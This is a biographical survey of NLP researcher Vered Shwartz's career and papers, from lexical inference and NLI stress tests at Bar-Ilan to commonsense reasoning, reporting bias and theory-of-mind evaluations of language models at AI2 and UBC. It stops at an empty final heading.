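# Vered Shwartz: career and research from Bar-Ilan University to UBC and the Vector Institute

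## Education and doctoral research at Bar-Ilan University, 2009 to 2019

Vered Shwartz is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to analyse or produce human language. She is an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment funded through Canada's national AI strategy, at the Vector Institute in Toronto. She did her doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where she studied how a computer can work out the relation between two words, such as that a cat is an animal, or that olive oil is made from olives but baby oil is not made from babies. Since then she has worked largely on language models, programs trained to predict the next or a missing word in text. She says on her homepage, *Vered Shwartz*, that her long-term goal is software that understands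 language as well as people do.

The outline below follows Shwartz's *Curriculum Vitae for Faculty Members* (2025). The year of the chair also appears on CIFAR's page *Vered Shwartz*.

| Years | Post or degree | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | Software engineer, then team leader (2008), then senior developer (2010) | Israel Defense Forces |
| 2009–2013 | BSc, computer science | Bar-Ilan University |
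| 2013–2015 | MSc, computer science | Bar-Ilan University |
| 2013–2014 | Visiting scholar | Alexandru Ioan Cuza University, Romania |
| 2015–2019 | PhD, computer science | Bar-Ilan University |
| Summer 2015 | Research intern | IBM |
| Summer 2017 | Research intern | Google |
| 2019–2021 | Postdoctoral researcher | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington, Seattle |
| Since September 2021 | Assistant professor | University of British Columbia |
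| Since 2022 | Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Vector Institute |

### Textual entailment and the relations between words

Ido Dagan, who supervised the thesis, founded the NLP laboratory at Bar-Ilan and was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society, in 2010. Bar-Ilan University credits him and his colleagues with establishing the study of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. They formalized the task in a series of workshops called the PASCAL challenges, according to *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022). Researchers now usually call it natural language inference (NLI) and allow three answers: entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction (it conflicts with the first), and neutral (it does neither).

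Lexical inference is the step from the meaning of one word or phrase to that of another, and answering a question often depends on it. Shwartz's lecture slides, *Acquiring Lexical Semantic Knowledge* (2018), give the example of a program asked when Donald Trump visited Alabama. The program has found one sentence about a visit to Huntsville and another about a visit to Mississippi. To choose correctly, it needs the information that Huntsville is in Alabama and Mississippi is not. Older systems looked up such facts in hand-built resources like WordNet, a database of synonyms, opposites and "kind of" relations. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *How are you two related*, Shwartz wrote that these resources lack many proper names and new words, as well as many links between the words they do contain.

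By the time Shwartz started her doctorate, much of the field had moved to word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, which a program computes from the contexts in which the word appears in a large collection of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. "Blue" and "red" can both come before "car" or "shirt", so their embeddings are similar. A program can use them to detect that the two words are related, but not how, because synonyms, opposites and members of the same category all get similar embeddings. In *Antonymy* (2016), a post on her blog for general readers, she noted that "tall" appears with many of the same neighbouring words as both "high" and "short". The difference matters in search, where someone looking for a map of the NYC subway would welcome results that say "New York City", but not a map of the Tokyo subway.

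In her thesis, "Learning High-Precision Lexical Inferences", Shwartz studied relations between concepts (such as "cat" and "animal"), relations within noun compounds (such as "baby oil"), and verb phrases that mean the same thing in some contexts (such as "X died at Y" and "X lived until Y"). She published a summary of the thesis as *Dissertation Abstract*.

### The 2016 method for hypernymy

A parrot is a kind of bird, so "bird" is a hypernym of "parrot". Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) built a program that takes two words and decides whether the second is a hypernym of the first, which they described in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*. Yoav Goldberg was also at Bar-Ilan.

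Earlier researchers had approached this in two ways. Some trained a classifier on the embeddings of the two words. Others searched a corpus for sentences containing both words and looked at the wording between them. Marti Hearst had listed a few indicative phrases in 1992, such as "Y such as X", and in 2004 Rion Snow and colleagues trained a classifier on all the grammatical paths that join two words. Their classifier treated each path as unrelated to the others, so what it learned from "X company is a Y" did not help it classify "X ltd is a Y". A later system, PATTY, replaced words on the path with wildcards or parts of speech. This caught more pairs, but a pattern like "X is VERB as Y" matches "X is rejected as Y" as well as "X is defined as Y".

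The Bar-Ilan method, HypeNET, also starts from paths. For the pair "parrot" and "bird", the program searches a grammatically analysed copy of Wikipedia for sentences that contain both words. From "parrot is a bird" it keeps only the grammatical path between them, in which "parrot" is the subject of "is" and "bird" is its complement. This drops the article "a" and leaves three elements, X, "be" and Y, where X and Y stand for the two words. For each element, the program records the word's dictionary form, its part of speech, its grammatical role and the direction of the link.

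Each of these four items has its own vector (a list of numbers), and the program joins the four end to end. It then feeds the joined vectors in order into a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence piece by piece while keeping a running record of what came before. The network's last output is the vector for the whole path. The vectors for words are embeddings, and those for "company" and "ltd" are similar, so the two paths that Snow's classifier treated as separate now get similar vectors.

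Two words usually share several paths. The program takes the average of the path vectors, weighted by frequency:

v(x, y) = Σ f(p) · o(p) / Σ f(p)

Here o(p) is the vector of path p, and f(p) is the number of times that path joins x and y. Suppose Wikipedia had eight sentences of the form "parrot is a bird" and two of the form "birds such as parrots". The weighted average would be 0.8 times the vector of the "is a" path plus 0.2 times the vector of the "such as" path. The program places the embedding of "parrot" before this average and the embedding of "bird" after it. A final layer turns the combined vector into two scores that add up to 1, and the program classifies the pair as hypernymy if the score for hypernymy is above 0.5.

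The team trained and tested the network on 70,679 word pairs from WordNet and three other databases (DBPedia, Wikidata and Yago), with four negative pairs for every positive one. The negative pairs either stood in some other relation, such as part and whole, or were hypernym pairs in reverse order, so a program that only detected relatedness would fail. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the program's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of true pairs it finds) on a scale from 0 to 1.

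| Method | Random split | No words shared between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Snow's paths | 0.589 | 0.556 |
| Snow's paths with wildcards | 0.676 | 0.624 |
| Best classifier on embeddings alone | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| HypeNET, paths and embeddings | 0.901 | 0.700 |

In 2015, Omer Levy, Dagan and others warned of a problem they called lexical memorisation. If the training pairs include "cat" and "animal", "dog" and "animal", and "cow" and "animal", a classifier may simply learn that "animal" is a typical hypernym and accept any word paired with it. Shwartz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with entirely separate vocabularies for training and testing, and the right-hand column gives those results.

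HypeNET still came first, but its lead over its own paths-only version shrank from 14 points to 4. Much of what the embeddings had added seems to have been information about single words. The team argued that this information is legitimate, since in ordinary use at least one of the two words will usually have appeared in the training data. They attributed HypeNET's own drop to over-generalisation, because with unfamiliar words the network relied on the bare path "X is Y", which also fits "chocolate is a big problem". The stricter test also left it with less than half as many training pairs.

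The program also did poorly on rare words. In a sample of 50 hypernym pairs it missed, 80% had occurred together fewer than 25 times in the corpus. About half of its false alarms were either synonyms or pairs in the wrong order. Many of these were near-synonyms like "fiction" and "story", where it is not obvious which word is more general.

### Noun compounds

A noun compound is a phrase of two or more nouns that doesn't state how they are related. People easily infer the relation, even in compounds they have never seen. A "parsley cake" is presumably made of parsley, while a "resignation cake" is eaten when someone leaves a bad job. Most compounds are rare, so a program's training data may not include a given one.

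Shwartz worked on this problem during her Google internship. In *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, Shwartz and Waterson (2018) reused HypeNET's path vectors to sort 19,158 compounds into 37 relations, such as purpose, topic and material. On a random split, an embedding-based method by Corina Dima scored slightly higher than theirs (F1 of 0.725 against 0.714). Memorisation was again part of the reason. "Travel guide" and "fishing guide" both express a topic, so a program that files every "guide" under topic will do well. When training and test compounds had no words in common, Dima's method fell to 0.334 and the best version of Shwartz and Waterson's to 0.429. They called all the methods' performance mediocre.

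A fixed list of relations causes trouble of its own. A "business zone" contains businesses, but business is also its purpose, and human annotators often disagree about which label to choose. Shwartz and Dagan (2018), in *Paraphrase to Explicate*, had the program spell the relation out as a phrase instead, as in "oil made of olives". From short word sequences that Google had collected on the web, they extracted 136,609 training examples such as "cake", "made of" and "apple". Earlier systems had learned only to supply the linking phrase. Shwartz and Dagan hid each of the three parts in turn, so that the network had to answer three questions:

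- What is the relation between cake and apple?
- What can cake be made of?
- What can be made of apple?

This training gives similar vectors to phrases that link similar nouns. The network can then interpret "parsley cake" even if the phrase was not in its training data, because parsley is similar enough to other cake ingredients.

On a public test from 2013, in which programs had to reproduce people's ranked paraphrases, the method scored 28.2 under a scheme that rewarded both coverage and precision. The best earlier systems had scored 23.1. Under a second scheme that rewarded only precision, the method scored 28.4, far below the 54.8 of a system that offered only a few common phrases. The method's main advantage was that its network produced paraphrases for all 181 test compounds, while a plain search of the same training data found them for 61.

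The method failed on idioms, interpreting "silver spoon" as a spoon made of silver and "monkey business" as a business that buys or raises monkeys. Shwartz and Dagan advised using it only on compounds whose meaning comes from their parts.

### *Breaking NLI Systems*

In November 2016 Shwartz wrote on her blog that textual entailment systems were not very good. By 2018 the published scores looked much better. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), with about 570,000 sentence pairs, had made it possible to train neural networks on the task. One of them, ESIM, reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with an estimated 87.7% for humans on the same test. These networks used embeddings and hardly any hand-built word knowledge, which raised the question of whether they had learned such knowledge from data.

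Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test set by taking sentences from SNLI's training set and changing one word, or occasionally a short phrase such as "electric guitar". Substituting a synonym or a hypernym gives a sentence that follows from the original. For example, if a girl is very sad, she is very unhappy. Substituting an opposite, or another member of the same category, gives a contradiction. A man holding a saxophone is not holding an electric guitar, because SNLI's annotators were told to assume that both sentences describe the same event. Every new word already occurred in the training set, so no system could fail because of unfamiliar vocabulary. Three crowd workers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained. People found them easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1%.

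| System, trained on SNLI | SNLI test | New test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 |

KIM, the system that stayed accurate, is ESIM with information from WordNet added, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that information fairly well. Their scores are less than a point apart on the SNLI test and almost 18 points apart on the new one. A simple rule that only looked up the two differing words in WordNet scored 85.8%.

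Glockner and colleagues also showed where the other networks went wrong. ESIM was right on 96.1% of the colour pairs but only 3.3% of the planet pairs, and SNLI's captions often mention colours but rarely planets. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% on word pairs that appeared in no contradictions in the training data, and 98.5% on pairs that appeared in a hundred or more. It could learn that two words exclude each other, but it needed examples of nearly every pair. Decomposable Attention, which kept its embeddings fixed, did worst on the contradicting words whose embeddings were most alike, the same weakness that Shwartz had described with "tall" and "short".

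About 87% of the test's pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the table, including KIM. The team acknowledged this imbalance and recommended the set only as a supplement to SNLI. Even so, the networks failed on the contradictions themselves, often treating two nearly identical sentences as if they must agree.

All these results predate large language models. The systems of 2016 to 2018 started from one fixed vector per word and learned the task from a few labelled datasets. Soon afterwards, researchers began building on language models that had already been trained on enormous amounts of text, and in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. Such a model can distinguish Mars from Venus without being trained on SNLI. But in *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (2021), a model trained for NLI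 still wrongly classified "Ford was awarded a medal" as following from "Ford awarded him the medal". Models have improved enormously since, so the 2018 scores don't show what they can do now. Shwartz returned to noun compounds in 2023, at UBC, to test the language model GPT-3.

### Honours and writing for general readers

The hypernymy paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the ACL's annual conference in 2016. That year Shwartz and Dagan also received the Best Paper Award at \*SEM, a conference on the study of meaning, for "Adding Context to Semantic Data-Driven Paraphrasing". LexNET, which extends HypeNET to several relations at once, won the main task of a 2016 competition in classifying word relations.

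Shwartz lists a Clore Foundation scholarship for excellent doctoral students under 2016 and a research excellence award from Malam Team, an Israeli IT company, under 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, where she became a postdoctoral researcher in 2019, gave her a Key Scientific Challenges award worth $10,000. She dates this award to 2018, but the acknowledgements in her 2018 papers give 2017 for both it and the Clore scholarship.

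Shwartz started her blog, *Probably Approximately a Scientific Blog*, in 2015, the year she began the PhD. It explains NLP and machine learning to readers without a technical background. Its topics include word representation, question answering and text classification, and there is a post on HypeNET with almost no mathematics. In November 2017 she wrote an article on automatic paraphrasing for *Babel*, a magazine about language.

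## Postdoctoral work on commonsense reasoning in Seattle, 2019 to 2021

Shwartz moved to Seattle in 2019 for a joint postdoctoral position at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute, and the University of Washington. She worked on commonsense reasoning, which means drawing everyday conclusions that writers leave unstated because people take them for granted. For example, most readers infer from "Alice let Bob stand in front of her at the concert" that Alice is taller than Bob.

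Her CV names no postdoctoral supervisor, but her main senior collaborator was Yejin Choi. Choi was a professor at Washington and a senior research manager at AI2, where she oversaw the Mosaic project, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' page *Yejin Choi*. She is the last author, usually the most senior, on four of the five 2020 papers described below. Choi and Shwartz both list a tutorial on common sense at the ACL's conference in July 2020. Rachel Rudinger, who also had a post at the University of Maryland, co-wrote two of the five papers.

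Shwartz also won a $50,000 award for Israeli women postdocs. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, dates the award to 2018, while Shwartz lists it under 2019 in her CV.

### From word relations to common sense

Shwartz's slides for a June 2021 talk, *Natural Language Inference*, suggest why she changed subject. She compared an NLI model from 2018 with a newer one on two sentences that differ on whether Charlie will visit his mother on Wednesday or Thursday evening. The older model predicted with 94.1% confidence that the second sentence followed from the first, the kind of mistake she and her colleagues had documented in 2018. The newer one, built on the language model RoBERTa, correctly chose contradiction. It still failed on a longer pair in which the two days were swapped, but language models had clearly reduced mistakes over single words.

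Gaps in world knowledge were harder to close. A cake baked with regular flour instead of self-rising flour will probably be flat, but a list of synonyms and hypernyms does not contain that fact. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, Shwartz also argued that developers can train a model on only a sample of the situations it will meet, and that common sense might help it deal reasonably with the others (UCSB Computer Science, *CS TALK*, 2022).

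### Self-Talk

Programs that needed background facts in 2020 often took them from a resource like ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, tried getting the facts from a language model instead. Their program works on multiple-choice questions and needs no training on them. In one example, Brett found an internship while at college and Ian did not, and the program must decide which of them found a job less quickly after graduation. It proceeds as follows:

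1. The researchers supply openings for questions, such as "What is the purpose of". The language model completes each opening five times, adding up to six tokens (words or pieces of words). One result is "What is the purpose of the internship?"
2. The program turns the question into the opening of an answer, "The purpose of the internship is", and the model completes it ten times. One completion is "to help people find jobs". The researchers call the resulting statement a clarification. The question has now served its purpose, and the program drops it.
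3. The program writes out the story once with Brett as the slower job-seeker and once with Ian, and adds each clarification to each version in turn.
4. A language model, which may be a different one, scores every combination. The program chooses the name in the combination with the lowest score.

The score measures how surprising a text is to the model:

CE(t₁ … tₙ) = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

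Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The score would be 1 if every token had a probability of one half, and 2 if every token had a probability of one quarter. A statement that internships help people find jobs should make "Ian found a job less quickly" more probable, and so lower its score. Only the lowest score for each answer counts, so one good clarification is enough, however many useless ones the model has produced.

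The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best version of each method. COMeT, the outside source of knowledge in the comparison, is a model trained on ATOMIC, a crowdsourced collection of everyday events with their causes and effects. The three program scores for COPA come from its development questions, and the other scores come from test questions.

| Benchmark | Subject | Language model alone | Self-Talk | With COMeT | People |
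|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causes and results | 53.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | General concepts | 34.0 | 26.9 | 36.2 | 88.9 |
| MC-TACO | Time and duration | 50.6 | 58.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 41.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 84.4 |
| PIQA | Physical tasks | 63.4 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 94.9 |
| WinoGrande | Who or what a blank refers to | 54.8 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 94.0 |

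Self-Talk improved results on four benchmarks, made almost no difference on WinoGrande and worsened results on CommonSenseQA. The 13-point gain on COPA came partly from picking the best pair of models. Averaged over all scoring models, the COPA gain was 4 to 8 points, depending on which model wrote the clarifications. Models with task-specific training still scored much higher, with 94.8% on COPA and 84.6% on WinoGrande.

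Shwartz and colleagues then checked whether the clarifications had helped for the right reasons. They asked crowd workers to judge clarifications, from both language models and outside sources, that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers considered about 60% of them true but only about 40% helpful. A clarification can apparently correct a model's answer just by adding words that make the right answer more probable. The team concluded that language models often solve such problems for what look like the wrong reasons.

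Within two years, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad", and later models learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

### *Thinking Like a Skeptic*

Many commonsense conclusions are provisional. People who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers and AI researchers call this defeasible inference. Its conclusions are reasonable given what is known, but new information can weaken or strengthen them. A deduction, by contrast, is either valid or invalid, as *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) explains, and new facts cannot make a valid one invalid.

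Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, added this idea to NLI. One of their examples goes:

- Premise: Two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills.
- Conclusion: The men are farmers.
- Strengthening fact: The dog is a sheep dog.
- Weakening fact: The men are studying a tour map.

SNLI, the dataset Shwartz had worked with at Bar-Ilan, labels such a premise and conclusion only as "neutral". The team took about 10,000 neutral pairs from SNLI, 24,000 events with a likely cause or effect from ATOMIC, and about 10,000 social rules such as "It is good to respect your parents". Crowd workers wrote facts that would make each conclusion more or less likely, without simply negating the conclusion or contradicting the premise. The finished dataset has about 231,000 of these facts.

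The team set programs two tasks: to classify a given fact as strengthening or weakening, and to write a new fact with the required effect. The scores below for the writing task are the percentage of facts that human judges found to have that effect.

| Source of the conclusions | Classifying: RoBERTa | Classifying: people | Writing: GPT-2 XL | Writing: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 81.6 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 83.5 |
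| ATOMIC | 78.3 | 78.2 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Social rules | 86.2 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 86.6 |

RoBERTa's near-human classification scores are less impressive because the workers' wording evidently gave away some of the answers. A version that saw only the new fact, without the premise or the conclusion, was right 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Rudinger and colleagues therefore concentrated on how well models wrote new facts, where GPT-2 XL trailed people by 16 to 19 points. The GPT-2 models also often gave contradictory answers. For between a third and a half of the inputs, the same sentence appeared among a model's five best strengthening facts and its five best weakening ones.

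Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, in which they trained a model to explain why a fact strengthened or weakened a conclusion. Most of the model's explanations were trivial.

These scores come from models that are now very old, but researchers are still working on the problem. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) uses the 2020 dataset, and *DERELAB* (2026) introduces a benchmark for defeasible reasoning and uses it to test newer models, including GPT-5.1.

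### Reporting bias

A language model has to get its common sense from text, but people seldom write down what everyone knows. As a result, text mentions the exceptional more often than the obvious, a tendency called reporting bias. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out that text mentions people murdering more often than breathing. Shwartz gave the same example in UBC Computer Science's *Introducing Dr. Vered Shwartz* (2021), and explained that nobody texts about breathing because it is trivial.

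Language models might overcome the problem by combining what they learn from many contexts. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested this by repeating Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

They began with things people do or that happen to them, from blinking to being murdered. They estimated the real frequencies from US statistics, then compared them with Google's counts of phrases on the web and with the scores the models gave each verb after openings such as "The person is". They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. All three models were further from the real frequencies than the phrase counts were. The phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each.

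The models did better than the counts on some common actions, including eating and blinking, but worse on thinking and breathing. They also exaggerated rare events. For example, BERT's top completion for "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suggested that BERT overestimated dying because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people. They also acknowledged that a model's scores are not frequencies, though researchers often use them to judge what is plausible.

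Next they looked at the outcomes of events. Given the prompt "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one model continued with water running in a steady stream. GPT-2 XL produced a similar ending, but also one in which the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

In the last test, the models had to fill in colour words missing from Wikipedia sentences, and they tended to confuse one colour with another. They were right between 49% and 56% of the time before any extra training, and between 68% and 70% after training on 1.17 million similar sentences, so more examples can correct some of the confusion. But Wikipedia has its own bias towards the unusual, and the sentences included oddities like a "blue cat".

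Shwartz and Choi concluded that language models pick up some facts that nobody states, but also amplify the overrepresentation of rare and newsworthy events in text. Later research on colour suggests that model size matters. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that models of about the same generation amplified the bias by around 5% for objects with one typical colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and found that they could overcome some forms of the bias. Shwartz and Choi's 2020 result is therefore good evidence about the models of its day, but not about all language models.

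### First names

News coverage also skews what models associate with names. In *You are grounded!* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Oyvind Tafjord, a researcher at AI2, prompted language models with first names and examined the words they predicted next. Given only "Donald", GPT-2 XL gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. The probability was 99.0% after an opening about a CNN report, and still 34.1% when the sentence introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend.

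The training text made a large difference. Across four kinds of opening, GPT-2 XL supplied the famous surname for an average of 44.7% of the people in the news whose names the team tested, compared with 5.3% for the original GPT, which was trained on fiction.

The team also had the models continue sentences such as "Donald is a" and measured the sentiment of the resulting texts. GPT-2 XL's texts about Donald had a negativity score of 0.546, against a mean of 0.331. The name with the most negative texts from that model was Alice, so politics can't explain all of the differences between names.

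To see whether such associations could affect practical uses, Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 question templates, each containing two names, and swapped the names. A large RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, changed its prediction in 9.8% of swaps, and in 34.6% of those involving "Hillary". The same model trained on WinoGrande did so in only 2.5%, perhaps because that dataset contains so many names of people who are not famous. The team warned that a program screening job applications might mark down a candidate for being named Donald. They did not test such a program, and they used only English models.

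### Social Chemistry 101

The social rules in the defeasible-inference dataset came from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a larger collection of 292,000 everyday rules about 104,000 situations. Shwartz is the third of the paper's five authors. The situations came from two Reddit forums, a set of short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind, as if explaining the basics of good behaviour to a five-year-old.

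The rules for a single situation can conflict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", one rule is that it is unacceptable to injure a person, and another is that it is OK to want revenge. Workers also labelled rules on 12 points, such as whether an action is legal, how much social pressure surrounds it and how many people would agree with the judgement. The team then trained language models to write rules for new situations. Human judges rated the rules from the best model, T5, about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance, but no model reliably wrote rules that matched all the requested labels.

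One objection to teaching machines social norms this way is that crowd workers' opinions are not shared by everyone and may be wrong. A model trained on them may present one group's views as the rules of society. Users of the public dataset can't easily check for this, because it leaves out the workers' age, gender and income. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for those details.

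Forbes and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They described their project as descriptive ethics, a record of what people judge to be acceptable, and did not claim that those judgements were correct. They also limited it to English-speaking cultures in North America and reported that answers varied somewhat with the workers' characteristics. Rudinger and colleagues gave a similar warning about the facts they had collected on social rules.

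This defence is fair when the dataset is treated as a record of opinion. It is weaker when developers use the data to guide a system's behaviour, because one worker's opinion then affects what the system does. Forbes and colleagues themselves offered the dataset for teaching AI models people's norms. They left other countries and languages to future research, and Shwartz studied cultural differences after moving to UBC.

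## Professor at UBC and chair at the Vector Institute, from 2021

Shwartz became an assistant professor at UBC on 1 September 2021. In *A common sense approach to machine learning*, she told UBC Science that several American universities she was considering had established NLP groups. UBC's group was smaller, so she saw more opportunity for growth there, and she thought UBC cared more about teaching than the average university.

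CIFAR, the research organisation that runs Canada's national AI strategy, named Shwartz one of eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs on 27 October 2022. The programme funds professors at their own universities and affiliates each of them with Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal or Vector in Toronto, so she can hold a chair through Vector while working in Vancouver. Seven of the eight were affiliated with Vector, including Shwartz and her UBC colleague Jeff Clune (Sandusky, 2022, *CIFAR, Amii and the Vector Institute name eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). Shwartz is also a faculty member at Vector and has served on its hiring committees.

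Her CV dates the chair from 2022 to 2027. In 2026, CIFAR renewed the chairs of Clune and another UBC professor, Danica Sutherland. UBC Computer Science's announcement, *CIFAR selects 3 UBC professors as new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, lists no renewal for Shwartz, whose term has not yet ended. In October 2026, she still described herself on her homepage as an assistant professor and a CIFAR AI Chair.

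### The lab and teaching

Shwartz began at UBC with three first-year PhD students. By May 2025 she was supervising six PhD and three master's students, most of them jointly with Raymond Ng, Giuseppe Carenini or Leonid Sigal at UBC, or Siva Reddy at McGill University. The lab tests and improves language models and vision-language models, which process images as well as text. It also works on cultural competence (how well a model knows and respects the customs, facts and norms of different cultures) and on uses of NLP in law and medicine.

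She created a graduate course on commonsense reasoning, which 19 students took in spring 2022 and 36 in spring 2024. She also substantially revised the undergraduate NLP course, which had 78 students in autumn 2024. Shwartz says in her CV that she starts from practical applications and builds intuition before going into details. The department gave her one of its six Incredible Instructor Awards in 2025, according to UBC Computer Science's *Awards*.

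### Chocolate bunnies and chocolate crocodiles

GPT-3 can explain that a "chocolate bunny" is chocolate in the shape of a bunny, but that explanation may have been in its training data. In *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (2023), Jordan Coil, an undergraduate at UBC, and Shwartz tried to separate memory from reasoning by also testing compounds that hardly anyone had used, such as "chocolate crocodile".

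They started with the public test from 2013 that Shwartz had used for her earlier paraphrasing method. In that test, 32 compounds appeared in both the training and the test data, and many paraphrases were vague, such as "drawing of chalk". One annotator had explained "rubber glove" as if it said "robber glove". After they corrected the data, 110 test compounds remained.

Coil and Shwartz trained T5 on the dataset and gave GPT-3, a larger model, ten examples. Crowd workers accepted 95.64% of GPT-3's paraphrases of the test compounds, compared with 65.35% of T5's. Automatic measures ranked T5 first because they reward wording similar to the reference answers, whose style T5 had learned to copy. T5 paraphrased "reflex action" uselessly as "action performed to perform reflexes".

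For the second test, they collected 105 rare or new compounds, mostly from a list of word pairs that first appeared in Google's book and web data after 2000, with 22 more from Twitter. They kept only those they could think of a sensible meaning for.

| Test | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Known compounds | 95.64% | not tested |
| Rare or new compounds | 83.81% | 73.33% |

The human score is probably too low. The crowd workers earned 12 cents per compound, which encouraged them to answer quickly, and interpreting a new concept takes time. Coil and Shwartz also found that the judges had marked some reasonable human answers wrong. GPT-3 therefore did well against hurried workers, but the result doesn't show how it compares with people who are trying hard.

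GPT-3's score fell by 12 points on the new compounds. One of its answers for "chocolate crocodile" was "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which doesn't mention chocolate. To look for copying, Coil and Shwartz searched a large collection of web text for three-, four- and five-word sequences from GPT-3's answers. Between 34% and 94% of the sequences appeared there, depending on the test and the sequence length. Correct answers overlapped with the web text more than incorrect ones did for known compounds, but less for new ones, so repeating familiar text helped less when the concept was unfamiliar. The overlap doesn't prove that GPT-3 copied its answers, because short sequences recur in anyone's writing and the collection was only a stand-in for GPT-3's training data.

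### Kosinski's claim about theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or knows. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket has understood that Sally's belief differs from the facts. In another version, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child must say what the character thinks is inside.

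Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave 40 such tasks to language models. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) he reported that models from before 2020 solved almost none, while a January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. A later version of GPT-3 solved 90% of the original tasks, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

No one had designed the models to do this. Kosinski's explanation is that human writing is full of people with differing beliefs, so keeping track of those beliefs helps a program predict the next word. He told PsyPost, in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), that language models are in essence models of the human mind.

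### *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*

Shwartz is the last author of *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023), which she wrote with a group that included her earlier collaborators Goldberg and Choi. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from its owner. The researchers suspected that language models were also relying on hints. The paper appeared in 2024 at a conference of the ACL's European chapter.

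Tomer Ullman had already shown that small changes to Kosinski's stories could make GPT-3 answer incorrectly. For example, the bag of popcorn might be transparent, so that the label no longer matters. Shapira and colleagues used such changes to build a dataset of 183 examples, 73 of them about moved objects. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on the original moved-object stories and 83.3% of the time when someone told the character about the move. The table shows three other changes.

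| Change to the story | GPT-3 (davinci-002) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about the other person | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 had apparently learned that characters in such stories are mistaken, and it answered as if they were even when they could see the object. In all three variations the character knows the truth, so a program that just names the object's real location will pass. The older model's higher scores therefore don't mean that it was better at theory of mind. The percentages also come from a small number of stories.

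A second comparison used ToMi, an older dataset that sometimes omits or repeats events, so that characters' beliefs are not always false. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but 52% on similar questions from ToMi. None of the 15 models tested did well on all six sets of tasks. One model reached 96% on a set of stories about moving shapes. On stories about social blunders, GPT-4 scored 27%, less than a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

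Shapira and colleagues suggested that reporting bias, which Shwartz had studied in Seattle, was part of the reason. People rarely write stories in which everyone knows the truth, because such stories are dull. Chatbots are also trained to be helpful, and may treat every detail in a question as important, including a label that nobody can read.

### Testing both sides

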